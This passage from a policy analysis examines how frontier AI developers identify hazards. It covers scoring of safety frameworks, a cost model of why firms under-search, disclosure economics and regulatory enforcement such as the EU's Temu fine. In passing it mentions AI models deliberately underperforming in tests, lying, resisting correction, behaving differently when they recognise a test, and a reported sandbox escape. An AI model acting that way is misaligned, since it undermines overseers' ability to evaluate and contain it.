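With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. It would have been 24 if the teams had shared 5 findings and about 17 if they had shared 7. The teams also have to agree on what counts as the same hazard, such as whether one team's "gives wrong doses" matches the other's "gives bad medical advice."

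A more serious problem is that some hazards are easier to find than others, and both teams tend to find the easy ones. Suppose the model has 40 hazards, 10 obvious and 30 obscure. Each team has an 80 percent chance of finding any obvious hazard and a 10 percent chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each team finds 8 obvious hazards and 3 obscure ones, and 6.7 hazards appear on both lists. The formula gives 11 × 11 / 6.7, or about 18 hazards in total. The teams would conclude that they had missed about 3 hazards, when they had missed about 25.

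The estimate leaves out hazards that neither team could find. If nobody on either team knows anything about hospitals, the estimate will be the same whether the model has no hospital hazards or fifty. Teams with similar backgrounds should therefore treat the result as a minimum. Teams with very different backgrounds, such as biology and computer security, may find so few of the same hazards that the formula gives too high a total.

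Comparing two teams' hazard lists is most useful to a regulator when the lists have little in common, because that is good evidence that neither team has found all the hazards. Lists that match closely could still be incomplete, since both teams may have read the same papers.

### What twelve companies committed to look for

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies. The researchers work for SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. They drew up 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company on each criterion from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (the highest possible standard). One researcher scored the criteria on risk identification, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

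The median score on risk identification was 16 percent. Scores ranged from 7 percent for Cohere, Microsoft and Naver to 32 percent for OpenAI. A framework that combined the companies' best provisions on each criterion would have scored 47 percent, so most of them could have improved a great deal by adopting provisions that others already had.

The 12 companies did worst on finding unknown risks. Nine scored zero, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent. Amazon and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, suggested that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks." None described a process for discovering new categories of risk, although OpenAI had promised one in an early version of its framework.

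Meta did better on a related criterion that SaferAI counted under risk treatment, scoring 50 percent for its internal process for identifying new risk domains. The process included periodic workshops, and Meta could add "entirely new risk domains" to its framework. But it gave few details of how often the workshops would take place or what they would involve.

Most companies also gave little explanation of why they had left out particular domains. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 percent for this. Cohere did explain that it excluded nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating models because research on them lacked mature methods. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk but did not explain which criteria the excluded categories failed to meet.

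According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria, one of which is that the danger must be measurable. This makes sense for deciding when to apply safeguards, since a threshold is useless if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. But if OpenAI used the same rule to decide what to look for, it would exclude any hazard that nobody has yet learned to measure. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also describes research categories, for which the company is still developing threat models and tests. These partly avoid the problem, but each is a danger that someone has already named, such as models deliberately underperforming in tests.

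Stelling and colleagues based their scores only on the frameworks, so a company could search widely for unknown risks and still score zero because it had not promised to do so. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but the researchers could not tell whether it still did this. They also scored only whether a commitment was present, not its quality. They call their benchmark aspirational, and they disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework.

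These limits matter more for judging how safe the companies are than for legal purposes. A large developer that searches for unknown risks without committing to do so in its framework can stop at any time without breaching SB 53's duty to follow that framework. The study therefore provides good evidence that the public can hold developers to little of this work, but not much evidence of how well developers can find new hazards.

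### Frameworks in 2026

Several developers published new or revised frameworks in 2026, after the versions that SaferAI scored. Anthropic, for instance, had been assessed on a 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This table compares the risk domains of five leading developers, using descriptions by the Future of Life Institute and, for OpenAI's newest framework, by OpenAI (2026):

| Developer and framework | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Harmful manipulation | Loss of control |
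|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (March 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | Yes, still exploratory | Yes, including automated research |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | Yes, still exploratory | Yes, as misalignment and automated AI research |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological | Yes | No separate domain | Yes |
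| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, with a numerical threshold for biological and chemical risks | Yes | No separate domain | Yes |

The other four companies in the index, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, had not published a safety framework by June 2026.

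Developers also disagree about how large a disaster has to be to count. Anthropic's compliance framework covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and xAI's threshold for malicious use is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, on which its new framework is based, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A hazard that could kill 300 people would be large enough to count under Anthropic's and xAI's thresholds but not under OpenAI's older framework.

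Five competing companies have arrived at nearly the same domains. Their agreement is weak evidence that the list is complete, because they draw on the same research and answer to many of the same laws. None of them has a domain for self-harm, the subject of the wrongful-death lawsuits, although a company may deal with it under other policies.

The new frameworks contain more than the earlier ones. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment and the company's internal use of its models, and Meta with explaining its risk identification and threat modelling in more detail. Its reviewers graded the companies' safety frameworks from B− for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. Each grade covers a company's whole approach, from identifying risks to governing them, so the grades can't be used to tell whether any company has improved at looking for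 unknown risks. The clearest progress has been in adding named categories, which is a different task from finding unknown risks.

The index also does not independently confirm SaferAI's findings, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. Seven outside experts assigned the grades, relying largely on public documents, and four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk.

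OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is a problem for the expertise argument. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracked three areas of capability, and the company announced that it would handle persuasion outside the framework, for example by restricting political campaigning with its tools. OpenAI's 2026 framework, which it wrote to explain how it meets SB 53 and the EU's code for general-purpose AI, covers harmful manipulation. SB 53 does not list manipulation, but the EU's code does. The code is therefore the most likely reason OpenAI added the subject, even though the company knew far more about its models than the people who drafted the code.

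## Why a developer may identify too few risks

Under a hazard identification duty, a developer that finds a hazard usually has to deal with it. That may mean retraining the model, turning away customers or postponing a release, any of which can cost far more than the tests that found the hazard. A developer that never looks avoids this expense, and its staff can truthfully say they know of no problem.

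### A worked example

An example with invented figures shows how the incentive works. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new model has a serious hazard. A $2 million search is certain to reveal the hazard if it exists, and removing it would cost another $40 million. If the developer leaves the hazard in place, there is a 5 percent chance of a $10 billion loss, of which the developer would bear $0.5 billion and other people would bear the rest.

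On average, then, an untreated hazard costs society $500 million and costs the developer $25 million. Before paying for the search, the two can expect to gain:

society: 0.1 × (500 − 40) = $46 million

developer: 0.1 × (25 − 40) = −$1.5 million

The total expected costs are:

| | Cost to the developer | Cost to society, including the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer does not search | 0.1 × 25 = $2.5 million | 0.1 × 500 = $50 million |
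| Developer searches and treats what it finds | 2 + 0.1 × 40 = $6 million | $6 million |

The developer does not search for risks because searching would leave it $3.5 million worse off, even though society would be $44 million better off.

The developer is even less willing to look for a hazard when it strongly suspects there is one. Finding a hazard costs the developer $15 million more than leaving it alone, so if the chance of a hazard were 50 percent, searching would leave the developer $9.5 million worse off.

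The developer would search if treatment cost less than $5 million. A company in this position may look hard for hazards it can fix with a filter and avoid looking for those that would require a new training run. Its list could be long and still omit the worst hazards.

The duty to treat only partly explains why this developer would not search. Without the duty, it would leave the hazard alone even if it knew about it, so a search would waste $2 million. The duty changes the decision when a search has other uses. Suppose the same tests would also reveal ordinary faults, and fixing those would earn the developer $3 million. It would then gain $1 million by running the tests if it had no duty to treat, but the duty turns that gain into an expected loss of $0.5 million, so it would not run them.

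### How large a fine would have to be

A fine for missing a hazard that was really there can reverse the decision. The developer will search if it expects the fine to exceed:

2 / 0.1 + 40 − 25 = $35 million

The first term is the cost of searching divided by the chance that there is a hazard to find. The rest is the extra cost of treating the hazard instead of leaving it.

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, far below this figure. Even if the state always discovered the omission and imposed the maximum, the developer would still save $3.4 million by not looking. The state would need to prove more than 35 separate violations to change the developer's decision, and the act does not clearly make an omission a violation.

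The $35 million is an expected fine, so the actual fine has to be larger if the regulator misses some omissions. If it catches one in four, the fine must exceed $140 million. If it learns of an omission only when the disaster happens, which it does one time in 20, the fine must exceed $700 million.

A fine based on turnover can reach such amounts. With a cap of 3 percent of worldwide turnover, as in the EU's AI Act, a company with $20 billion in turnover could owe $600 million. If the regulator always imposed the maximum, it would need to catch only about 6 percent of omissions. But for a company with $600 million in turnover, the maximum would be $18 million, which is too little even if the regulator caught every omission. A small company can build a model whose hazards are as expensive to treat as those of a large company's model.

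### Economic models of testing and disclosure

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller decides whether to test a product and may have to publish the result. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found that when testing is free, a seller will choose not to test only if disclosure is mandatory. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested and is hiding a bad result, so the seller does better to test and publish. If disclosure is mandatory, buyers can take silence to mean that the seller has not tested, so the seller can safely stay ignorant.

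Less testing is not always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that when investigation costs money, voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to investigate. A seller who can hide bad results may pay for a survey just for the chance of good results to advertise. Shavell found it socially desirable to require sellers to disclose, but his model assumes that buyer and seller know equally little beforehand and that the seller has all the bargaining power.

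*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products will cause. Buyers cannot tell whether a silent firm knows. Suppose there are 100 firms, half with harmless products and half with products that cause $20 of harm per unit, and 40 of them test. If disclosure is voluntary, the 20 with good results publish them, and the 20 with bad results stay silent along with the 60 that never tested. Buyers who reason correctly will expect $12.50 of harm per unit from a silent firm's product, so a firm that knows the true figure is $20 gains by hiding it. Mandatory disclosure removes this gain, which makes testing less valuable to each firm, so fewer firms test.

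Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they could not find a simple condition that determines which. Firms produce more test results under voluntary disclosure but can hide the bad ones, while mandatory disclosure gives buyers every result that exists. Polinsky and Shavell also expect firms to test too little under mandatory disclosure, because a firm captures only part of the benefit. If demand is linear, the firm's gain from the information is exactly half of society's.

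These results hold if firms face no liability or are liable only for negligence, where a firm pays only if it took too little care. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product causes. Buyers then expect full compensation and ignore the risk, so the two disclosure rules have the same effect. But this assumes the firm can pay. A developer that would go bankrupt after a $10 billion loss bears only part of it, even under strict liability.

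*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) probably contains the closest model to an AI developer's position, because the seller already suspects a problem. Its example is a homeowner who suspects, after ten years in a house, that underground water threatens the foundations. When a survey is mainly useful for finding defects that need repair, mandatory disclosure leads owners of sound houses to pay for unnecessary surveys to show that they have nothing to hide. It also discourages owners with the strongest suspicions from investigating, so buyers cannot distinguish them from owners of better houses. Mandatory disclosure is still the better rule in the basic model, but voluntary disclosure can be better under some other assumptions, for example if owners can make repairs before selling.

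All of these models concern buyers. Most of the people an AI-assisted epidemic could kill are not the developer's customers, so they can't punish its silence by buying from someone else. The models also don't show how much less a real company would search. But they give good reason to expect that developers will search less if a law burdens them for the risks they find, unless they also face a burden for not looking.

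One remedy is to require developers to search for hazards. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly regulate how firms acquire information, mandatory disclosure would do no harm. In the worked example, a guaranteed fine of just over $3.5 million for failing to search would be enough to make the developer search, because it would owe the fine whether or not there was a hazard. But an adequate search is hard to specify. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test for fire resistance for 30 minutes, but not for poisonous smoke. A developer could likewise run every test a regulator had thought of and still miss the hazards those tests don't cover.

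### Vague promises, lawsuits and rivals

SB 53 also affects how a developer words its framework. A promise to test whether every model can help with nerve agents binds the company, whereas "we may evaluate chemical risks as appropriate" gives the Attorney General much less to enforce. The company's lawyers will tend to prefer the vaguer wording, even if its engineers intend to run the test every time.

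Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 frameworks they studied used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. They add that this discretion may be practical when the technology is so uncertain. Companies wrote many of these frameworks before SB 53 passed, so the law can't have caused much of the vagueness, but it gives companies a reason not to make the frameworks more precise.

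Written findings can also hurt a company in court. Polinsky and Shavell cite lawsuits over undisclosed risks from drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco. In one, company papers showed that the device maker Guidant had considered warning doctors of hazards. A plaintiff's lawyer would much rather have a memo describing the danger than argue that the company should have known about it. An engineer who has heard this from the legal department may raise a worry in conversation without writing it down, which makes it easier for the company to forget.

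Competition raises the cost of treatment. If the developer in the worked example also lost $30 million in sales to a rival while it fixed the hazard, the expected fine needed to make it search would rise from $35 million to $65 million. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could decline across the industry if companies measure their risks against one another's.

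### Reasons to look anyway

Liability, by contrast, gives developers a reason to search for hazards. The developer in the worked example expects to bear $0.5 billion of the $10 billion loss. If it expected to bear more than $1.2 billion, it would search even without a fine. Courts could also weaken the advantage of ignorance by holding companies responsible for hazards they should have known about.

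Insurers could help if they asked what a company had tested and charged more for poor answers. An insurer that could not judge the tests might make things worse, because the developer would no longer bear even its $25 million share of the expected loss.

Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI developers often respond to public evaluations because their reputation affects their ability to recruit researchers and their relations with regulators. OpenAI's announcement in August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra is also evidence that developers do not always avoid findings that work against their interests. OpenAI had run the tests, published an unwelcome result and accepted tighter controls on its own work.

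But a company can also damage its reputation by being candid. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures. KQED points out that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others does not prove that they had none. As with Polinsky and Shavell's silent firms, the public cannot tell a developer with nothing to report from one that never checked or one that found failures and kept quiet.

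Staff may be the best safeguard, because they know which tests the company decided not to run. SB 53's protections make it safer for some employees to speak up. xAI also lets employees report concerns anonymously if they think the company is not following its framework. That channel is less suited to an employee who thinks the framework omits a hazard, since the company may still be following the framework.

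### OpenAI and persuasion

Companies have removed risks and thresholds from their frameworks several times since 2025. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, but dropped it in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would stop assessing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, an ability that might help someone swing an election.

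OpenAI said it was concentrating on the risks that mattered most, and would track a capability only if the danger was plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It did not say in its announcement which of these criteria persuasion failed. Persuasion may have failed the last one, since a propaganda campaign takes weeks and others can respond to it, whereas nobody can recall a released virus. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion by restricting political uses of its tools, applying its rules for model behaviour, and investigating misuse.

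Monitoring for influence operations after a model's release may be a better way to study persuasion than laboratory tests. A test in which a model changes a volunteer's mind is weak evidence about elections, while real influence operations leave traces that investigators can examine. But monitoring finds the harm only after it has begun, and a company that doesn't test before release has no test results that could give it a reason to delay.

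The same revision made other parts of the framework more specific. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review, lists the responses that a "High" capability triggers, such as security controls and safeguards against misuse, but notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to the more dangerous "Critical" level. A company trying only to escape obligations would have had little reason to specify any responses. However, OpenAI's 2026 framework covers harmful manipulation again, most likely because the EU's code requires it. This weakens the argument that OpenAI was simply learning.

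### xAI and its thresholds

In a draft framework from February 2025, xAI (2025) proposed that its safeguards would be adequate only if its model Grok stayed within stated limits on a set of tests. It gave example limits and promised to choose the final ones later. For malicious use, they were:

| Test | Example limit | Comparison score given by xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (laboratory skills) | 15% | 35.4%, best models |
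| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biological knowledge) | 65% | 82.2%, GPT-4 |
| ProtocolQA (repairing laboratory protocols) | 50% | 79%, human experts |
| BioLP-bench (finding errors in protocols) | 20% | 38.4%, human experts |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 35%, leading model |
| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous hacking knowledge) | 50% | 55.3%, GPT-4 |

The draft also had five example limits for loss of control, covering lying, seeking power and resisting correction.

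xAI planned to publish a new version within three months but took six. The August 2025 framework from xAI (2025) dropped all six limits in the table and kept only one from the draft, which required Grok to lie in fewer than half the cases on an honesty test called MASK. It added a new limit: Grok had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A critical review, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, called the loss of the draft's thresholds the biggest difference between the versions, and described the limit on lying as "crazy."

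xAI said it would add more thresholds, and that sound, realistic tests were hard to build because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. The comparison scores support two explanations for the change. Existing models had already exceeded four of the six limits, so xAI would have had to suppress many of Grok's answers or miss its own targets, and dropping the limits spared it that expense. But a limit that GPT-4, a model from 2023, had already exceeded may not have been a good sign of catastrophic danger. Counting how often Grok answers restricted questions measures the safeguard more directly.

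The statutory list in SB 53 broadened one company's framework. At the end of 2025, xAI (2025) published its first framework under the act and adopted the act's definition of catastrophic risk. This replaced xAI's own threshold of more than 100 deaths with the act's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The framework kept the same two limits on Grok's answers.

xAI (2026) made the next revision in June 2026, updating the framework included in the Future of Life Institute's comparison. The revision adds harmful manipulation, following the EU's code, and a process for finding other kinds of risk, which starts with a taxonomy of the risks involved in training or deploying a model. In 2025, xAI had relied on its basic refusal policy for hacking because outside tests found its models less capable than a human professional. It now says frontier models can give attackers meaningful help. But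 the sections on assessing and accepting risks no longer contain either numerical limit. xAI still promises to apply acceptance criteria, but without published limits, outsiders cannot check whether a model meets them.

xAI thus promised to look for more hazards while making it harder to show that it had handled them badly. The worked example suggests why a company might accept that combination, since a wider search costs less if the company keeps control over what a finding obliges it to do.

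### Evasion or learning

According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. A company that must stop work when it finds a dangerous capability has a strong reason not to find one. A weaker promise may therefore encourage more testing, but it also makes the company less likely to act on the results.

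A company trying to avoid obligations might publish the same revision as a company that had learned its tests were poor. Both would say they were concentrating on the most important risks, but only the second would be telling the truth. Stelling and colleagues note that without change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from weaker commitments. Reasons alone would not be enough to distinguish them, because a company evading its duty would also give reasons.

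The visible cases are also a biased sample. Critics could compare xAI's framework with its draft only because xAI had published the draft. A company that never listed persuasion or proposed a limit on virology scores has nothing to delete, so it attracts no headlines, even though it may have looked for fewer hazards from the start. If critics and regulators focus on deletions, companies will learn to start with short lists.

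Internal records would be much better evidence. If xAI deleted a limit that Grok was about to exceed, and had no better test ready, evasion would be the likelier explanation. If its researchers had already found that high scores did not reflect any real ability to make a weapon, the deletion would look like learning. The public does not have xAI's test results.

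## How a regulator can contest a missing risk

A regulator that suspects a developer has left a serious hazard out of its risk assessment needs four things to make the developer look again. The law must contain a duty that the omission breaches. The regulator must also have enough information to notice the gap, a standard for deciding what a competent search would have found, and a remedy strong enough to change what the developer does.

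The developer of the chatbot that drafts schedules for patients who want to stop their psychiatric medication might be legally required only to publish a risk assessment. It would then comply by publishing one, whatever the assessment left out. If the law instead requires a proper search for risks but the regulator sees only a summary, the regulator may never learn that nobody tested long conversations. If it finds out, the developer can reply that no reasonable company would have tested them, and the regulator needs some basis for disagreeing. If the regulator wins the argument but can only impose a $10,000 fine, the developer may pay it and leave the chatbot unchanged.

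Strength in one of these can partly make up for weakness in another. For instance, if the law makes the company prove that it did enough, as British law does, the regulator has less need of a standard to judge it against, because the company has to supply the argument.

### Who has to prove what in Britain

British employers must ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable. Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an employer accused of breaching such a duty has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Criminal law usually puts the burden of proof on the prosecution, and in 1975 a member of Parliament asked the government to restore that rule. The minister refused, saying that defendants would already have considered what precautions were practicable because the act required them to (Hansard, 1975). A company should therefore have its defence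 ready if it has done this analysis, and will struggle to produce one if it has not.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in *R v Chargot* (2008) how much the prosecution must show before this burden shifts. An employee of Chargot Limited had died while driving a dumper truck. Horlock and Snarr's *Proving it in reverse* explains that the question was whether prosecutors had to identify the particular acts or omissions that breached the duty, or only prove that a risk of injury existed. The Lords held that prosecutors need only prove that the employer had not achieved the result the act requires. The employer must then show that it could not reasonably have done more.

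In *EGS Ltd, R. v* (2009), the Court of Appeal applied this to a hazard that the company had missed. In April 2006, a nine-year-old boy leaned through a 16-centimetre gap between an electric gate and its pillar and pressed the exit button on the inside. The gate opened and crushed him. The director of EGS, the small firm that had installed the gate's electronics, had seen the gap but not recognized it as a hazard. A manager at a large supplier testified that installers commonly put the button there, and the government's specialist agreed that no standard prohibited it.

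The trial judge threw out the charge because he thought prosecutors had to prove that a reasonable company would have appreciated the risk. The Court of Appeal held that they had to prove only that the risk was more than trivial or fanciful, and that EGS had a case to answer because a child could reach the button. The court allowed the case to resume but did not find EGS guilty.

After the EGS ruling, a company that missed a hazard can't stop a British prosecution under the general duty by saying that nobody in its industry had thought of it. The company can still argue that an accident was unforeseeable when it tries to prove that it took every reasonable precaution.

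The prosecution's advantage is much smaller if nobody has been hurt. Lord Hope, who gave the leading opinion in *Chargot*, said that an injury at work is itself evidence of a breach, but that without one, prosecutors must identify the particular risk and prove how the employer breached its duty. He also said that the act is meant to address material risks, not to remove every danger. His example was a headmaster who was convicted after a pupil fell from a playground step. The Court of Appeal set aside the conviction because there was no evidence that the school had exposed the child to a real risk. A regulator trying to prevent a catastrophe therefore still needs a good account of the risk the company missed.

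An inspector who believes an employer is breaking safety law can serve an improvement notice, which orders the employer to fix the breach by a given date. If the work involves a risk of serious injury, the inspector can serve a prohibition notice, which stops the work until the employer deals with the danger. The employer can appeal to a tribunal, but ignoring a notice is a crime. An inspector who found that a bakery's assessment omitted flour dust could order the bakery to assess it before an explosion happened, and without asking a court for a fine.

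### Refusing an offshore safety case

An offshore operator needs HSE's approval before it starts work, so HSE can object to a missing hazard while it can still refuse that approval. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, guidance for inspectors under the regulations in force before 2015, treats a safety case as deficient if its hazard identification is so inadequate that it undermines the operator's decisions about risk. HSE would not usually refuse a safety case for leaving out a minor hazard, but it would for leaving out a possible gas explosion beside the crew's quarters.

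HSE assesses operators' hazard identification against its *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, published in 2006. Operators must use a systematic process to identify all reasonably foreseeable major accident hazards and the events that could trigger them. They must describe every major accident scenario, including those that might affect only a few people, and would normally consult the workforce. The principles do not list every hazard, so HSE's specialists have to judge from their experience of other installations whether one is missing.

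HSE rarely needs to refuse a case outright. Staff first return any case that has no realistic prospect of acceptance, and specialists then assess the rest in detail. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*, an inspector who finds a problem that could affect acceptance sends the operator an "issue note," and HSE never rejects a case without first giving the operator a chance to fix the problem. So if an inspector notices that a case omits what happens when a supply ship hits a gas pipe, the operator can analyse the collision and resubmit. The public may never hear of the omission, and a count of formal refusals would greatly understate how often inspectors find missing risks.

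Operating an installation without an accepted case is an offence, but the threat of delay can be powerful on its own. If a new platform would earn $1 million a day, waiting two months for HSE's acceptance would cost its owner $60 million, which is 60 times the maximum penalty under SB 53.

HSE's review still depends on what the operator tells it. Under its guidance, inspectors do not verify the information in a safety case before accepting it, and "demonstrate" means "show" rather than "prove." HSE treats an intentionally misleading case as a serious breach. But an operator that left out a design change in good faith could also mislead inspectors, because they would be looking for hazards in the old design.

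### Known or reasonably foreseeable hazards in food

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most American food other than meat and poultry, has a standard based on more outside evidence. Its rule on hazard analysis, 21 CFR 117.130, requires a food facility to identify and evaluate the "known or reasonably foreseeable hazards" for each type of food it handles. The facility must base its analysis on experience, illness data, scientific reports and other information. It must consider biological hazards such as bacteria, chemical hazards such as pesticides and allergens, and physical hazards such as broken glass. It must put the analysis in writing, even if it concludes that no hazard needs a control.

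Suppose a company grinds black pepper and its written hazard analysis covers metal fragments and pesticides but not *Salmonella*. An inspector can read the analysis at the plant and see the omission. If the company replies that none of its customers has ever fallen ill, the inspector can point to past *Salmonella* outbreaks from other companies' spices to show that the hazard was known.

The FDA can then identify the omission in a warning letter and ask how the company will correct it. If the company does not correct it, the agency can go to court to seize the food or stop production. It can also suspend the registration of a facility whose food has a reasonable probability of causing serious illness or death, which stops the facility from selling food in the United States. The FDA publishes its warning letters, so other spice companies can learn what the agency expects their analyses to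 include.

This standard depends on the record of past illness. If a new processing method created a toxin that nobody had studied, the inspector would have no outbreak to cite and could easily miss the hazard too. Past cases are also scarce in frontier AI, though not for every hazard. Once several families have sued over chatbots that encouraged self-harm, a developer can hardly call that hazard unforeseeable, and a rule like the FDA's would require the developer's next assessment to cover it.

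### The European Commission's case against Temu

The clearest recent example of a regulator contesting a technology company's risk assessment comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest online platforms to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks of their services. Systemic risks under the DSA include the spread of illegal products and other harms to the public, not only the advanced-model risks that the AI Act calls systemic.

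On May 28, 2026, the European Commission fined Temu, a Chinese-owned online marketplace, €200 million for failing to assess its risks diligently. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the risk assessment Temu filed in 2024 relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu itself. The assessment seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. Temu also failed to assess properly how its recommendations, and its programme for influencers who promote products, could spread illegal goods.

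The Commission didn't have to rely on Temu for its evidence. An independent testing organization bought products from the site on the Commission's behalf. A very high percentage of the chargers it selected failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained chemicals above legal limits or had parts that could come off and choke a child. Customs and product safety authorities also supplied data, and the Commission had twice sent Temu formal requests for information.

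These tests gave the Commission an unusually good benchmark. The law already defines an unsafe charger, so the Commission could compare the number of illegal products the testers found with the number Temu's assessment would lead a reader to expect. It did not have to persuade anyone that unsafe chargers were a hazard worth considering.

Temu had considered illegal products, which the DSA lists as a risk, but had not investigated them well enough on its own site, so its fault was only partly an omission. The closest thing to a missing hazard was the effect of its recommendations and influencers, but the DSA also requires platforms to consider their recommender systems. The case is good evidence that a regulator can punish a superficial assessment of a listed risk, but weaker evidence that it could punish a company for missing a kind of harm the law doesn't mention.

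Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* that Temu called the fine disproportionate and said it concerned the company's first assessment under the act. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA*, raises the broader objection that the act defines the duties vaguely and relies on companies to incriminate themselves.

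The point about vagueness is serious, because a company should be able to tell what the law requires before it pays €200 million. But the Commission's complaints were fairly specific, and a marketplace does not need detailed rules to know that it should look at what is sold on its own site. The point about self-incrimination applies to almost any hazard identification duty, and it is also why companies might fear writing down their findings. But Temu got into trouble for finding too little, which should make other platforms less confident that a reassuring assessment is the safe choice.

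In addition to paying the fine, Temu had to submit an action plan by August 28, 2026. Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reported on October 26 that the Commission had endorsed the plan. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, Temu will do a risk analysis specific to its platform and measure whether its precautions reduce the risk. It will also examine the limits of its content moderation, the effect of its recommendations, and how sellers use its features to promote illegal goods. It has four months to produce an interim assessment covering the six months to the end of November.

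The Commission thus required Temu to reassess its risks, but the process has been slow. The Commission opened proceedings in October 2024, published *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2025) in July 2025, and fined Temu ten months later. Temu's interim assessment is due around the end of February 2027, more than two years after the investigation began, and customers could buy unsafe chargers throughout that time.

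### What the AI Office can do

The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. A provider that omits a systemic risk can therefore breach the act even if it has made no false statements and kept its commitments.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce this duty through its AI Office. The office can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. A scientific panel can also alert the office if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU.

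The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the duty itself, giving incomplete or misleading answers, or refusing access to a model. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can also require the provider to reduce that risk. In some cases it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market, and withdrawal could cost the developer of a popular model far more than the fine.

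These powers are only months old, so the Temu case is the best guide to how the Commission might use them. The office could adapt the shopping exercise by testing a model for a hazard that the developer's assessment omitted. For example, it could run thousands of long conversations about medication and count how often the model helped someone stop taking it.

Interpreting the count would be harder than testing a charger. Suppose the model gave dangerous advice in 3 of every 1,000 such conversations. The office would have no equivalent of an electrical standard for judging whether that is too many, and the developer could say that the testers' questions were unlike those of real patients. The office would also have to show that the hazard met the act's definition of systemic risk, which requires, among other things, that the harm arise from the model's most advanced capabilities. If much older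 models gave the same bad advice, the developer could argue that the risk was not systemic.

Speed matters more for AI models than for chargers. The Commission took almost 19 months from opening its case against Temu to fining it. At that pace, a case opened in August 2026 would produce a fine in about March 2028, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model several times. The office could act much sooner by demanding documents or testing a model as soon as it comes out, but it would need staff who could tell within weeks what an assessment had missed.

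### Whether California could act on an omission

Failing to notice a risk is not itself a violation of SB 53, so the Attorney General would have to argue that the omission made a document deficient or a statement misleading, or that it broke a promise. How easy that would be to argue depends on what the developer left out.

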